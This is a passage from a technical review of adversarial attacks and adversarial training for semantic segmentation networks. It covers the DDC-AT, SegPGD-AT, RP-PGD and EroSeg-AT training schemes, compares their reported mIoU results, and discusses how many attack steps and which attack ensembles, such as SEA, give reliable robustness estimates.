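| TsallisPGD | not tested | 30.7% |

The two losses already run with APGD barely changed. SegPGD improved by 9 points and CosPGD by 22, enough for both to overtake Jensen-Shannon, so much of their apparent weakness came from how Croce and colleagues had run them. CosPGD's results may also have been affected by how its weight was calculated. Croce and colleagues wrote their own code for CosPGD after corresponding with its designers. They describe its weight with a sigmoid, which squashes each logit separately, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues use softmax. For a wrong pixel with logits of 0 for the right class and 2.94 for the other, the softmax weight is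 0.05 and the sigmoid weight is 0.47, so the sigmoid version suppresses wrong pixels far less. Plain cross-entropy remained well behind even with the better optimiser, which confirms that the loss itself matters.

Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses over 21 combinations of network and radius, and TsallisPGD had the best average rank, at 1.38 for accuracy and 1.57 for mIoU. Masked cross-entropy came second for accuracy and CosPGD for mIoU. Most of TsallisPGD's leads were small, often less than a point, and the comparison left out the balanced masked loss, the strongest earlier single attack on mIoU. On the three robust networks that both groups attacked, Croce and colleagues report lower mIoU with that loss than TsallisPGD achieved in seven of nine cases, including 6.7% against 9.7% on the PASCAL VOC UPerNet at 12/255. TsallisPGD is therefore the best single choice so far for lowering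 accuracy, but not for lowering mIoU. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* calls CosPGD the state of the art for per-pixel tasks, which is no longer true for segmentation.

Other recent work addresses an adversary who cannot compute gradients through the target network and has to attack a substitute, hoping that the perturbation transfers. *FSPGD* (2025) bases its attack on the similarity of internal features. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) keep ordinary cross-entropy and change the image. At each attack step they make several copies of the image, keep a random rectangle in every grid cell of each copy, black out the rest and add up the losses. They reason that segmentation networks use context, such as the motorcycle under a rider, to correct errors that a perturbation causes, and that hiding parts of the scene during the attack weakens this effect. They report an average gain of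 8.55% in transfer success over earlier methods.

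## How does divide-and-conquer adversarial training work?

Xu and colleagues introduced dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT) in a 2020 preprint and presented it at the ICCV conference in 2021. Most of the attack losses described above did not exist when they began this work. They attacked the training images using BIM with ordinary cross-entropy, and concentrated on what the network should learn from each pixel of the attacked images. The division only determines which part of the network learns from which pixel, although Halmosi and colleagues also describe divide-and-conquer as an attack.

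### The half-adversarial baseline

Xu and colleagues first built a simple scheme called standard adversarial training (SAT). The program loads a batch of images and attacks them with three steps of BIM. It then combines the clean versions of the first half with the attacked versions of the second half into a training batch, so no image appears in both forms. The network learns from the average cross-entropy over this batch.

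Xu and colleagues include clean images in each training batch because they found that adversarial training slows convergence on clean images, as it does in classification. They also cite Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who used mixed batches to scale adversarial training to large classifiers. The paper gives no results for fully adversarial batches, so it doesn't show how much the clean half helps or how much it reduces robustness. Halmosi and colleagues later found that the choice between mixed and fully adversarial batches matters a great deal.

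Even with half the batch clean, SAT lowered the clean mIoU of a PSPNet from 76.9% to 74.3% on PASCAL VOC and from 74.6% to 69.0% on Cityscapes. DDC-AT is meant to recover some of that loss and also add robustness.

### Pixels that flip and pixels that don't

An attack rarely changes the label of every pixel. DDC-AT sorts the pixels of a clean image $x$ by comparing the network's labels before and after the attack:

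$$A = \{i : \arg\max f(x)_i = \arg\max f(x^{\text{adv}})_i\}, \qquad B = \{i : \arg\max f(x)_i \neq \arg\max f(x^{\text{adv}})_i\}.$$

Xu and colleagues say that pixels in $B$ have the "boundary property". The clean and attacked versions of such a pixel fall on opposite sides of a class boundary, and the clean version probably lies close to it. They argue that the two versions look very different to the network, which makes it hard for the same output layers to learn both. The two versions of a pixel in $A$ look alike, so learning them together should be easy.

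The definition ignores the ground truth, so a pixel that shows a pedestrian belongs to $A$ if the network labels it "road" both before and after the attack. Membership also depends on the attack's strength, because three steps of BIM leave some pixels in $A$ that a stronger attack would flip. The design relies on assumptions about how far pixels lie from the boundary and how difficult joint training is for pixels in $B$, but the paper measures neither.

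### Three branches on one backbone

During training, the network has a shared backbone (a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet) and three output branches:

- The main branch, $f_n$, predicts classes. It should receive the clean pixels in $A$ and every attacked pixel.
- The auxiliary branch, $f_a$, also predicts classes. It should receive the clean pixels in $B$.
- The mask branch, $f_m$, predicts for each pixel which of the other two should handle it.

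The mask branch outputs a map $p$ with a 1 for each pixel it sends to the auxiliary branch and a 0 for each pixel it sends to the main branch. The program merges the two sets of class scores accordingly, multiplying pixel by pixel:

$$o = p \odot f_a(x) + (1-p) \odot f_n(x).$$

The mask branch needs a training target of its own, the mask label $M$. The program computes it as follows:

1. Pass the clean image through the three branches, merge the scores and record the label of each pixel.
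2. Attack the image, using the cross-entropy of the main branch alone.
3. Pass the attacked image through the three branches, merge the scores and record the labels again.
4. For the clean image, set $M$ to 1 wherever the two labels differ and to 0 elsewhere.
5. For the attacked image, set $M$ to 0 everywhere, because all attacked pixels belong in the main branch.

The labels need no extra annotation, but they do take computation. Step 4 requires attacking every image in the clean half of the batch, even though the network is never trained to segment the attacked versions. With three attack steps, attacking the whole batch instead of half raises the computation from about 2.5 to about 4 times that of ordinary training, not counting the extra branches.

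### The three losses

With $d$ for the number of pixels and $\text{CE}$ for the cross-entropy of one pixel, the losses are

$$L_n = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (1-p_i)\,\text{CE}(f_n(x)_i, y_i), \qquad L_a = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i p_i\,\text{CE}(f_a(x)_i, y_i), \qquad L_m = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \text{CE}(f_m(x)_i, M_i),$$

and the total is $L_{\text{all}} = \lambda_1 L_n + \lambda_2 L_a + \lambda_3 L_m$. Xu and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

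The predicted map $p$, rather than the mask label $M$, determines which branch learns from a pixel. If the mask branch misclassifies a pixel, that pixel goes to the wrong branch for that update. Because $p$ contains only zeros and ones, $L_n$ and $L_a$ pass no gradient to the mask branch, which learns from $L_m$ alone. The shared backbone learns from all three losses. The published pseudocode makes two updates per batch, one with $L_n$ and $L_a$ and another with $L_m$.

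### One patch through one iteration

In this invented example, four neighbouring pixels lie on the edge of a pedestrian in an image from the clean half of the batch. The mask branch sends pixel 2 to the auxiliary branch and the other three to the main branch. For the attacked version of the image, it correctly sends all four to the main branch.

| Pixel | True class | Label on clean image | Label on attacked image | Mask label $M$ | Branch that learns from it |
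|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | road | road | road | 0 | main |
| 2 | road | road | pedestrian | 1 | auxiliary |
| 3 | pedestrian | pedestrian | road | 1 | main |
| 4 | pedestrian | road | road | 0 | main |

Pixel 1 is in $A$ and pixel 2 is in $B$, and the mask branch has placed both correctly. Pixel 3 also flips, but the mask branch missed it, so the main branch learns from it this time. Pixel 4 has the same wrong label in both versions, so it counts as lacking the boundary property, and the main branch has to correct it.

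Suppose that on the clean image the main branch gives the true class a probability of 0.9 for pixel 1, 0.6 for pixel 3 and 0.3 for pixel 4, while the auxiliary branch gives 0.7 for pixel 2. Then

$$L_n = -\tfrac{1}{4}(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.6 + \ln 0.3) = 0.455, \qquad L_a = -\tfrac{1}{4}\ln 0.7 = 0.089.$$

If the mask branch assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8 to the correct mask labels, then $L_m = 0.439$ and the total loss is 0.983. More than two thirds of $L_m$ comes from pixel 3, so the update mainly trains the mask branch to send similar pixels to the auxiliary branch.

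The program now discards the attacked version of this image. For an image in the other half of the batch, it instead discards the clean version, sets all four mask labels to 0 and trains the main branch on the attacked pixels.

### Why pixels move to the main branch

Xu and colleagues expect set $B$ to empty during training, because clean pixels in $B$ become robust in the auxiliary branch, turn into pixels of $A$ and move to the main branch. They tracked the share of pixels in $B$ over about 50 epochs on PASCAL VOC, where it stayed below 12%, and about 400 on Cityscapes, where it stayed below 15%. On both datasets the share approached zero by the end of training, and the share predicted by the mask branch followed it.

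Once the mask branch outputs 0 almost everywhere, the merged prediction is almost the same as the main branch's own. Removing the other two branches therefore changes the prediction very little, and the deployed network is no larger or slower than an ordinary PSPNet or DeepLabv3.

The curves show that $B$ shrinks, but not that the auxiliary branch causes it. Once the mask branch works well, the auxiliary branch receives only clean pixels, so nothing trains it directly against attacks. Pixel 2 in the example leaves $B$ when the auxiliary branch's label for the clean version matches the main branch's label for the attacked version. The auxiliary branch already labels the clean version correctly, so the main branch has to improve, and its training on attacked pixels could achieve that without the auxiliary branch. SAT should also reduce the number of flipped pixels, but the paper has no curve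 for SAT.

The emptying of $B$ is also weak evidence of robustness, because it reflects only the three-step attack used in training. On PASCAL VOC, the DDC-AT PSPNet scored 76.0% mIoU on clean validation images and 75.6% under two steps of BIM, but only 47.9% under four steps, one more than in training.

### Reported results on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes

Xu and colleagues trained a PSPNet and a DeepLabv3 on each dataset and tested them at a radius of 0.03, with up to seven steps of BIM and with three other attacks. DeepFool treats the network as locally linear and looks for a small perturbation that crosses a class boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) balances the size of the perturbation against the gap between the right class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. A three-step version of BIM limits the l2 norm, the overall size of the perturbation, instead of the largest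 change to any colour value. The table gives class-wise mIoU under white-box attack, in percent. For SAT and DDC-AT, each figure is the mean of two training runs.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | BIM, 2 steps | BIM, 4 steps | BIM, 6 steps | BIM, l2 | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, PSPNet | Ordinary | 76.9 | 18.9 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 15.7 | 40.3 | 3.3 |
| | SAT | 74.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 | 27.9 | 36.4 | 59.0 | 65.5 |
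| | DDC-AT | 76.0 | 75.6 | 47.9 | 33.8 | 37.1 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| VOC, DeepLabv3 | Ordinary | 77.5 | 19.6 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 16.7 | 39.3 | 3.9 |
| | SAT | 72.7 | 62.4 | 43.1 | 28.8 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 66.0 |
| | DDC-AT | 75.2 | 69.9 | 43.6 | 32.3 | 37.8 | 60.4 | 67.1 |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet | Ordinary | 74.6 | 26.2 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 22.7 | 35.8 | 13.8 |
| | SAT | 69.0 | 46.7 | 32.9 | 25.8 | 45.8 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| | DDC-AT | 71.7 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 28.7 | 46.7 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
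| Cityscapes, DeepLabv3 | Ordinary | 74.8 | 26.0 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 22.6 | 31.5 | 13.8 |
| | SAT | 69.4 | 46.1 | 31.8 | 26.2 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 48.4 |
| | DDC-AT | 71.3 | 50.9 | 34.9 | 29.0 | 46.8 | 57.4 | 50.5 |

The best-supported result is the gain on clean images. DDC-AT recovered between a third and two thirds of the mIoU that SAT had lost. Halmosi and colleagues later rescored the released networks without the overlapping tiles and mirrored copies that Xu and colleagues had used for clean images. DDC-AT still beat SAT in all four settings, by 0.7 to 4.1 points.

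Under BIM, DDC-AT scored 0.5 to 7.5 points higher than SAT in every comparison in the table. Xu and colleagues claim that on PASCAL VOC, SAT's best case is almost DDC-AT's worst case at every number of steps. Their means and standard deviations support this at two steps, but the ranges overlap for both networks at four steps and for PSPNet at six. On Cityscapes the ranges never overlap. The standard deviations are very uncertain because each comes from only two runs.

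### How demanding the attacks were

These attacks all come from image classification, and several were weak here. DeepFool left even the undefended PSPNet at 40.3% on PASCAL VOC. The C&W attack broke the undefended networks on that dataset but left the SAT PSPNet at 65.5%, whereas six steps of BIM lowered it to 27.9%. The two-step BIM attack can't use the whole radius, since two steps of 0.01 move a colour value by at most 0.02, but the test script that Xu and colleagues released uses two steps. They did not try Dense Adversary Generation, which ignores pixels that are already misclassified and had been available since 2017.

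They ran BIM for 10 and 20 steps on PASCAL VOC. Mean mIoU changed by no more than 2.5 points from its value at six steps, and they took the result as a lower bound on each method's performance under attack. The result shows only where this one attack levels off, and Croce and colleagues later reduced the PASCAL VOC networks' performance to zero with better attacks.

In the black-box tests, the adversary computed perturbations on an adversarially trained DeepLabv3 and applied them to PSPNet, or the reverse. Under six-step attacks, DDC-AT scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher than SAT across the two datasets. On PASCAL VOC, PSPNet scored 46.1% with DDC-AT and 44.9% with SAT.

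In the two-step tests, perturbations from a substitute network harmed the defended networks more than the white-box attack did, a result Xu and colleagues do not discuss. On PASCAL VOC, the DDC-AT PSPNet scored 61.5% with the substitute's perturbations and 75.6% under the white-box attack. For SAT, the figures were 56.5% and 68.1%. An adversary with full access to the network could also have used the substitute's perturbations, so the white-box attack missed more damaging perturbations within the same limits. The undefended PSPNet showed the expected order, scoring lower under the white-box attack (18.9%) than with the substitute's perturbations (24.0%). The defended networks' gradients were therefore a poor guide for a short attack, and the high two-step scores overstate these networks' robustness.

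Xu and colleagues also used two steps for BIM when they compared DDC-AT with four earlier defences on Cityscapes. The strongest of the four was Bär and colleagues' 2020 teacher-student method, which trains several networks and takes a majority vote. Under white-box attack on PSPNet, it scored 47.9%, compared with 46.7% for SAT and 50.2% for DDC-AT. It beat DDC-AT on DeepLabv3, 50.3% to 47.8%, when the perturbations came from a substitute network, although Xu and colleagues write that DDC-AT outperformed all four.

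### What the ablations test

Xu and colleagues trained two variants on PASCAL VOC to check their division of pixels. DDC-AT-M sends both the clean and the attacked versions of the pixels in $B$ to the auxiliary branch. DDC-AT-N sends only the attacked versions there and trains the main branch on all clean pixels. They tested both variants using only the main branch.

On PSPNet, the original division did best throughout. Under six steps of BIM, DDC-AT scored 33.8%, DDC-AT-N 31.8% and DDC-AT-M 30.4%. Xu and colleagues write that DDC-AT was also consistently better on DeepLabv3, but in their own results DDC-AT-M scored higher there at two steps (72.0% against 69.9%) and at four (45.1% against 43.6%). Its standard deviations in those tests were above 4 points, so the results don't show which division is better on DeepLabv3.

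All three versions beat SAT on clean images and at six steps, on both networks, regardless of which pixels went to the auxiliary branch. The ablations therefore support adding the branches more clearly than the argument about boundary pixels. By the end of training, DDC-AT sends nearly every pixel to the main branch, much as SAT does, so its advantage must come from something earlier in training. It may come from keeping difficult clean pixels away from the main branch at first, as Xu and colleagues believe. The backbone may also benefit from learning to predict which pixels an attack will flip. The paper doesn't test a version that keeps the mask loss but sends every pixel to the main branch, which would help separate these explanations.

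## Does training on attacks that weight pixels differently help?

Xu and colleagues changed what the network learns from attacked images, but they made those images with an ordinary cross-entropy attack. Gu and colleagues instead kept the simple half-adversarial training scheme and replaced its attack with SegPGD, which gives correctly labelled pixels more weight than misclassified ones. Other groups have since trained with other weightings. Reported results for such schemes range from nine points of mIoU above ordinary PGD training to almost five points below it.

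### A stronger attack for the same computation

Every attack step adds computation to training, so developers want each one to do as much damage as possible. A SegPGD step takes about as much computation as a PGD step, because the forward pass already produces the labels that SegPGD needs to sort the pixels. If SegPGD makes the network misclassify more pixels in three steps than PGD does, the network trains on more damaging images for about the same computation. Single-step attacks would need even less, and refined versions of them work for training image classifiers. But Gu and colleagues argue that in segmentation one step causes too few pixel errors to be useful.

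However, an image with more misclassified pixels is not necessarily better for training. In the min-max formula for adversarial training, the attack tries to maximize a loss, normally cross-entropy, and the network then learns to reduce it. PGD tries to maximize that loss directly, whereas SegPGD tries to maximize a reweighted version of it. A SegPGD image may therefore contain more errors than a PGD image but have a lower total cross-entropy, and only experiments can show which trains the more robust network.

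### How SegPGD-AT works

Adversarial training with SegPGD (SegPGD-AT) splits each batch in two and attacks the second half with a radius of 0.03. It then computes ordinary cross-entropy on the clean half and the attacked half, and updates the network using the sum of the two losses. SegPGD weights pixels differently only when it builds the perturbation, and the training loss counts every pixel equally.

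Gu and colleagues trained with three or seven attack steps. In the three-step attack, the weight of a misclassified pixel relative to a correctly classified one is 0, then 1/5, then 1/2. In the seven-step attack it rises from 0 to 3/4, so the longer attack ends up closer to plain PGD.

The results are averages over two training runs of each network. The table shows the class-wise mIoU of PSPNet on clean images and under a 100-step PGD attack.

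| Dataset | Training attack | Clean | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | PGD, 3 steps | 71.28 | 3.95 |
| | SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.01 | 13.04 |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 69.85 | 22.80 |
| | SegPGD, 7 steps | 70.21 | 23.13 |
| PASCAL VOC | PGD, 3 steps | 74.51 | 13.89 |
| | SegPGD, 3 steps | 75.38 | 14.49 |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 74.99 | 16.97 |
| | SegPGD, 7 steps | 74.45 | 19.23 |

On Cityscapes, training with SegPGD instead of plain PGD adds 9.1 points with three attack steps but only 0.3 with seven. Increasing plain PGD from three steps to seven adds 18.9 points, about twice what changing the loss adds at three steps, but raises training compute from about 2.5 to about 4.5 times that of ordinary training. The better loss seems to make up for too few steps and to add little once there are enough.

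The pattern is reversed on PASCAL VOC, where the gain is 0.6 points at three steps and 2.3 at seven. The seven-step gain is partly due to testing with PGD. When Gu and colleagues attacked the same networks with 100 steps of SegPGD instead, it shrank to 0.8 points (16.20% against 17.03%), about the same as the three-step gain of 0.7 under that attack. Both gains are too small to mean much with only two training runs.

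The SegPGD paper reports that SegPGD training made networks more robust than PGD training did under every attack tested. Its PASCAL VOC results contain two exceptions, both under the l2 version of BIM, where PGD training did better by 1.4 points with three steps and 2.1 with seven. The paper also reports a large lead over DDC-AT, but SegPGD accounts for little of that lead on PSPNet. On PASCAL VOC, DDC-AT scored 10.5% under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 13.9% for training with three steps of plain PGD. On Cityscapes, DDC-AT scored 12.97%, almost the same as three-step SegPGD-AT.

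Perturbations computed on another network give a reason to distrust some of these scores. On PASCAL VOC, a DeepLabv3 trained with three steps of SegPGD scored 18.2% when attacked directly with 100 steps of PGD. It scored lower on images perturbed to attack a PSPNet, at 16.9% with PGD and 13.4% with SegPGD. The direct attack therefore missed more damaging perturbations within the radius, as in Xu and colleagues' two-step tests. In this black-box test, SegPGD training still scored about one point higher than PGD training.

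### The comparison with fully adversarial batches

Halmosi and colleagues tested networks trained on PGD and SegPGD attacks against an ensemble of ten attacks. For half-adversarial training, they used the PGD networks that Xu and colleagues had released and trained the SegPGD networks themselves. Both kinds fell to almost zero mIoU, so the results don't show which training attack works better. They also trained both kinds with fully adversarial batches, using three attack steps, and found some differences between those networks.

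On Cityscapes, training on SegPGD raised robust class-wise mIoU from 16.4% to 20.3% for PSPNet and from 15.7% to 20.7% for DeepLabv3. Robust accuracy rose much more, from 51.5% to 69.8% for PSPNet and from 48.4% to 68.8% for DeepLabv3. Clean mIoU fell by about 1.5 points. On PASCAL VOC, robust mIoU rose by only half a point on each network, from 5.4% to 5.9% and from 5.7% to 6.2%.

This is the best evidence that changing the attack loss can improve training. The ensemble contains several kinds of attack, so the SegPGD networks' gain is not due only to resisting the attack used in training, and it appears on both Cityscapes networks. However, the result comes from one training run per setting, and Halmosi and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with seven steps, where Gu and colleagues' advantage on the same dataset had almost disappeared.

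### Three regions and class prototypes

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RP-PGD*, consider SegPGD's division into correct and wrong pixels too rough, because it treats a pixel that was wrong from the start like one that the attack has just flipped. Their attack keeps a record of each pixel's labels and sorts the pixels into three regions:

- The true region contains pixels that the network has labelled correctly on the clean image and at every attack step so far.
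- The boundary region contains pixels that were correct on the clean image but that the attack has flipped at least once.
- The false region contains pixels that were already wrong on the clean image.

At step $i$ of $N$, the cross-entropy of a pixel receives the weight

$$\lambda_{\text{true}} = \frac{2N-i}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{boundary}} = \frac{i-1}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{false}} = \frac{1}{2N}.$$

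In a three-step attack, the true region's weight falls from 5/6 to 1/2, the boundary region's rises from 0 to 1/3, and the false region's stays at 1/6. The rising boundary weight is meant to stop flipped pixels from reverting. Yet a pixel that does revert stays in the boundary region for the rest of the attack, where it has less weight than a pixel that never flipped, whereas SegPGD would give both the same weight.

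To justify giving the false region a low weight, Zhang and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on a PSPNet and found that less than 1% of the initially wrong pixels ever became correct. This supports Gu and colleagues' assumption that natural errors tend to persist under attack. But plain cross-entropy focuses heavily on wrong pixels, so the experiment does not show that they would stay wrong if the attack largely ignored them.

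The second part of RP-PGD works on the network's internal features. For each class, it averages the features of the pixels in the true region into one vector, the prototype. It then raises the average cosine similarity between the prototypes of different classes, so that the classes are harder to separate in the final layer. The region loss makes up three quarters of the total loss and the prototype loss one quarter.

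Zhang and colleagues train on a mixture of clean images and images attacked in this way. They claim that this protects networks against a variety of strong attacks without adding computation when the trained network is run. Another group later trained networks with both this method and its own, and found Zhang and colleagues' method slightly better than PGD training.

### Starting with the least confident pixels

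That other group is Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who had earlier designed SegTrans. Their *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* introduces an attack called EroSeg and a training scheme, EroSeg-AT. The attack starts with pixels that the network labels correctly but with low confidence, then moves on to those it labels more confidently. Like SegTrans, it is meant to disrupt the network's use of context, here by causing errors at the low-confidence pixels first and using them to cause errors at neighbouring pixels.

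A pixel's confidence is the highest probability the network gives to any class. At attack step $t$, EroSeg keeps the correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below the threshold

$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \tau_0 = 0.8, \quad \beta = 0.8.$$

The threshold is 0.91 at the first step, 0.96 at the second and 0.98 at the third. A three-step training attack therefore never works on pixels above 98% confidence, while a seven-step attack reaches a threshold of 0.999. With $m_i^t$ equal to 1 for the selected pixels and 0 for the others, the loss is

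$$L_t = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i m_i^t\, w_i\, \text{CE}_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 0.7 & \text{if pixel } i \text{ is foreground,} \\ 0.3 & \text{if it is background.} \end{cases}$$

The foreground weight makes sense on PASCAL VOC, where background covers most of the pixels. Song and colleagues define background as class 0, which is road in the usual Cityscapes numbering. They do not say whether they adapted the rule for Cityscapes.

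Their motivating experiment is less informative than it seems. They attacked only the pixels that the network classified correctly with a confidence of 1, found little effect, and concluded that these pixels are stable. But the cross-entropy gradient of such a pixel is zero, so the attack had almost no gradient to follow, even if the pixel was vulnerable. Matyasko and colleagues' TsallisPGD does nearly the opposite, giving confidently correct pixels extra influence at the start.

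### What the EroSeg-AT results show

Song and colleagues trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with five attacks and tested all the networks at a radius of 8/255 against the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD with 10 and 20 steps. The table gives mIoU under 20-step PGD, the most demanding of the three tests.

| Training attack | VOC, DeepLabv3 | Cityscapes, DeepLabv3 | VOC, PSPNet | Cityscapes, PSPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
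| PGD, 3 steps | 21.1 | 19.2 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 20.5 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| CosPGD, 3 steps | 20.4 | 17.3 | 14.2 | 15.7 |
| RP-PGD, 3 steps | 21.1 | 19.5 | 17.6 | 15.9 |
| EroSeg, 3 steps | 21.6 | 21.0 | 18.5 | 16.4 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 25.1 | 21.9 | 18.0 | 20.7 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 24.6 | 20.0 | 17.1 | 16.0 |
| CosPGD, 7 steps | 25.1 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 20.8 |
| RP-PGD, 7 steps | 26.0 | 24.6 | 20.1 | 20.9 |
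| EroSeg, 7 steps | 26.6 | 25.4 | 21.9 | 21.4 |

EroSeg-AT came first in every column and had the highest clean mIoU of the five training schemes at both step counts. It led PGD training by 0.6 to 3.9 points and RP-PGD, the runner-up, by 0.5 to 1.8. Song and colleagues describe a larger margin because they compare EroSeg-AT with the average of all four other schemes. Averaged over the three attacks and four settings, they report 30.86% for EroSeg-AT with three steps and 34.00% with seven, compared with 28.65% and 31.53% for "existing methods". RP-PGD alone averages 29.79% and 32.71%, so EroSeg-AT leads the best earlier scheme by a little over one point.

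The SegPGD rows suggest that such comparisons can depend on who does the training. SegPGD training scored below plain PGD training in seven of the eight comparisons. With PSPNet on Cityscapes and seven steps, it scored 4.7 points lower, whereas Gu and colleagues had found a gain of 0.8 under 20 steps of PGD. Several of the differences between schemes are smaller than the gap between these two groups' results, and Song and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between runs.

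The tests were also weak for a 2026 paper. Song and colleagues ran attacks of up to 50 steps when they compared EroSeg with other attacks, but they tested the adversarially trained networks with at most 20 steps of PGD and no ensemble attack. They also did not test those networks with SegPGD, CosPGD or EroSeg, although they show that ten steps of EroSeg reduce the mIoU of networks on PASCAL VOC to below 3%. The Carlini-Wagner attack adds little evidence of robustness, because it can rank networks in the wrong order. In Gu and colleagues' results, PSPNets trained with seven steps of PGD scored 7 to 10 points lower under the Carlini-Wagner attack than those trained with three steps, but higher under 100 steps of PGD.

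The step size raises another doubt. Song and colleagues list a setting $\alpha = 0.001$ without defining it. If $\alpha$ is the step size, as it usually is, a three-step training attack can change each colour value by at most 0.003, about a tenth of the radius. If the test attacks used the same step size, even 20 steps could change a value by at most about two thirds of the radius.

The EroSeg-AT paper also doesn't state what share of each batch was attacked. Its training objective adds the loss on every clean image to the loss on its attacked version, which suggests that clean images stayed in training throughout. Other networks trained on such mixtures have kept high clean scores and done well against short attacks, but collapsed under Halmosi and colleagues' attack ensemble. EroSeg-AT may fare better, but its published results don't rule out the same outcome.

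### Why a good attack loss may be a poor training loss

Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training with their segmentation losses gave no improvement, even though these losses made much stronger attacks than cross-entropy. They therefore trained all their published robust networks with plain PGD on cross-entropy. They give no figures for the failed attempts.

Their explanation is that the properties that make the Jensen-Shannon divergence good for attacking are harmful in training. The gradient of this loss nearly vanishes for pixels the network gets badly wrong, which are the pixels it most needs to learn from.

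This argument applies to the loss that updates the weights. SegPGD-AT changes only the attack, so the argument does not count against it, or against EroSeg-AT if its update also uses plain cross-entropy, as its stated objective implies. Croce and colleagues do not say whether they replaced the loss in the attack, in the weight update or in both. They are unlikely to have used masked cross-entropy for the update, because the network would learn nothing from the pixels it got wrong. For that loss, at least, they presumably changed only the attack, and if so, their negative result is relevant to the other schemes.

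Differences in the training set-up may explain part of the conflict. SegPGD-AT needs all three of its steps of 0.01 to cross a radius of 0.03, leaving none to spare. Croce and colleagues used the same step size with a radius of 4/255, about 0.016, and up to five steps, which can cover about three times the radius. Ordinary PGD may already find good training images under those conditions. This explanation fits the Cityscapes results of Gu and colleagues, where SegPGD's advantage disappears when the number of steps rises from three to seven, but not their PASCAL VOC results, where the gain was small even with three steps.

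## How many attack steps, and which attacks, give a reliable estimate?

The number of attack steps in a test can change a robustness score more than the choice of training method. In one case, an adversarially trained network's mIoU fell from 29% to 4% when the attack went from 10 steps to 100. But more steps don't guarantee a reliable estimate, because an attack can stall at a perturbation that a different attack would improve on. The most dependable tests so far run several attacks of a few hundred steps each on every image and keep the most damaging result.

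### How scores fall as the number of steps rises

Gu and colleagues attacked PSPNets on Cityscapes with PGD runs of four lengths, using a radius of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01. The table gives class-wise mIoU in percent.

| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.98 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.28 | 28.79 | 17.30 | 9.29 | 3.95 |
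| SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.01 | 33.52 | 25.23 | 19.22 | 13.04 |
| DDC-AT | 71.86 | 24.40 | 20.90 | 17.93 | 12.97 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.85 | 26.00 | 24.75 | 23.86 | 22.80 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 70.21 | 27.13 | 25.56 | 24.29 | 23.13 |

Under 10-step attacks, the two networks trained on three-step attacks score highest. Under 100-step attacks, the two trained on seven-step attacks lead by almost 10 points or more. A developer who tested with 10 steps would choose three-step SegPGD training, which takes less computation and seems 6 points more robust than the seven-step version, and would end up with the weaker network.

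The curves can also look flatter than they are when the step count is plotted on a linear axis. DDC-AT loses 3.5 points between 10 and 20 steps, 3.0 between 20 and 40, and 5.0 between 40 and 100. The last drop looks gentle on such a plot because it is spread over 60 steps. Per doubling of the step count, the losses are 3.5, 3.0 and about 3.8 points, so the decline shows no sign of slowing by 100 steps.

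The order also changes on PASCAL VOC, where DDC-AT has the highest score of the five adversarially trained PSPNets at 10 steps (28.46%) and the lowest at 100 (10.51%). With three-step PGD training, the score falls only 6 points over the same range, from 20.04% to 13.89%, compared with 25 points on Cityscapes. A step count that seems sufficient on one dataset may therefore be far too low on another, even with the same architecture and training method.

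Gu and colleagues attribute the slow progress to cross-entropy, which directs much of each step at pixels that are already misclassified. This matters much less for ordinary networks because they are fragile. Ten steps reduce the ordinary PSPNet to 0.96% on Cityscapes and 5.21% on PASCAL VOC.

### High scores under weak attacks

Some attacks leave the mIoU high no matter how many steps they run. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet on PASCAL VOC with three-step SegPGD, and it has a clean mIoU of 75.4%. They tested it with the following attacks, among others.

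| Attack | mIoU |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 59.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 56.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 26.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 14.5% |
| SegPGD, 100 steps | 10.3% |

The adversarially trained network keeps three quarters of its clean mIoU under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but about a seventh under 100 steps of SegPGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack had reduced an ordinary PSPNet to 4.7% mIoU, so an attack can succeed against an undefended network and still be too weak to test an adversarially trained one.

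### How SEA works

Croce and colleagues designed the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) as a standard test for perturbations limited by a radius. It attacks every image three times, once each with masked cross-entropy, balanced masked cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence. The balanced loss targets mIoU, and the other two target pixel accuracy. Each run takes 300 steps of APGD, a PGD variant that shortens its steps when progress stalls.

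In early experiments, they noticed that these runs sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used. Raising the radius eventually brought accuracy down to zero, so the gradients still pointed towards damaging perturbations and the difficulty lay in the search. They therefore let the attack begin outside the permitted radius and split the 300 steps in the ratio 3:3:4:

1. Run 90 steps at twice the radius, which means 16/255 for a test at 8/255.
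2. Clip the perturbation to 1.5 times the radius and run another 90 steps from there.
3. Clip it to the permitted radius and run the last 120 steps.

The final image obeys the limit, because the last stage never leaves the permitted radius.

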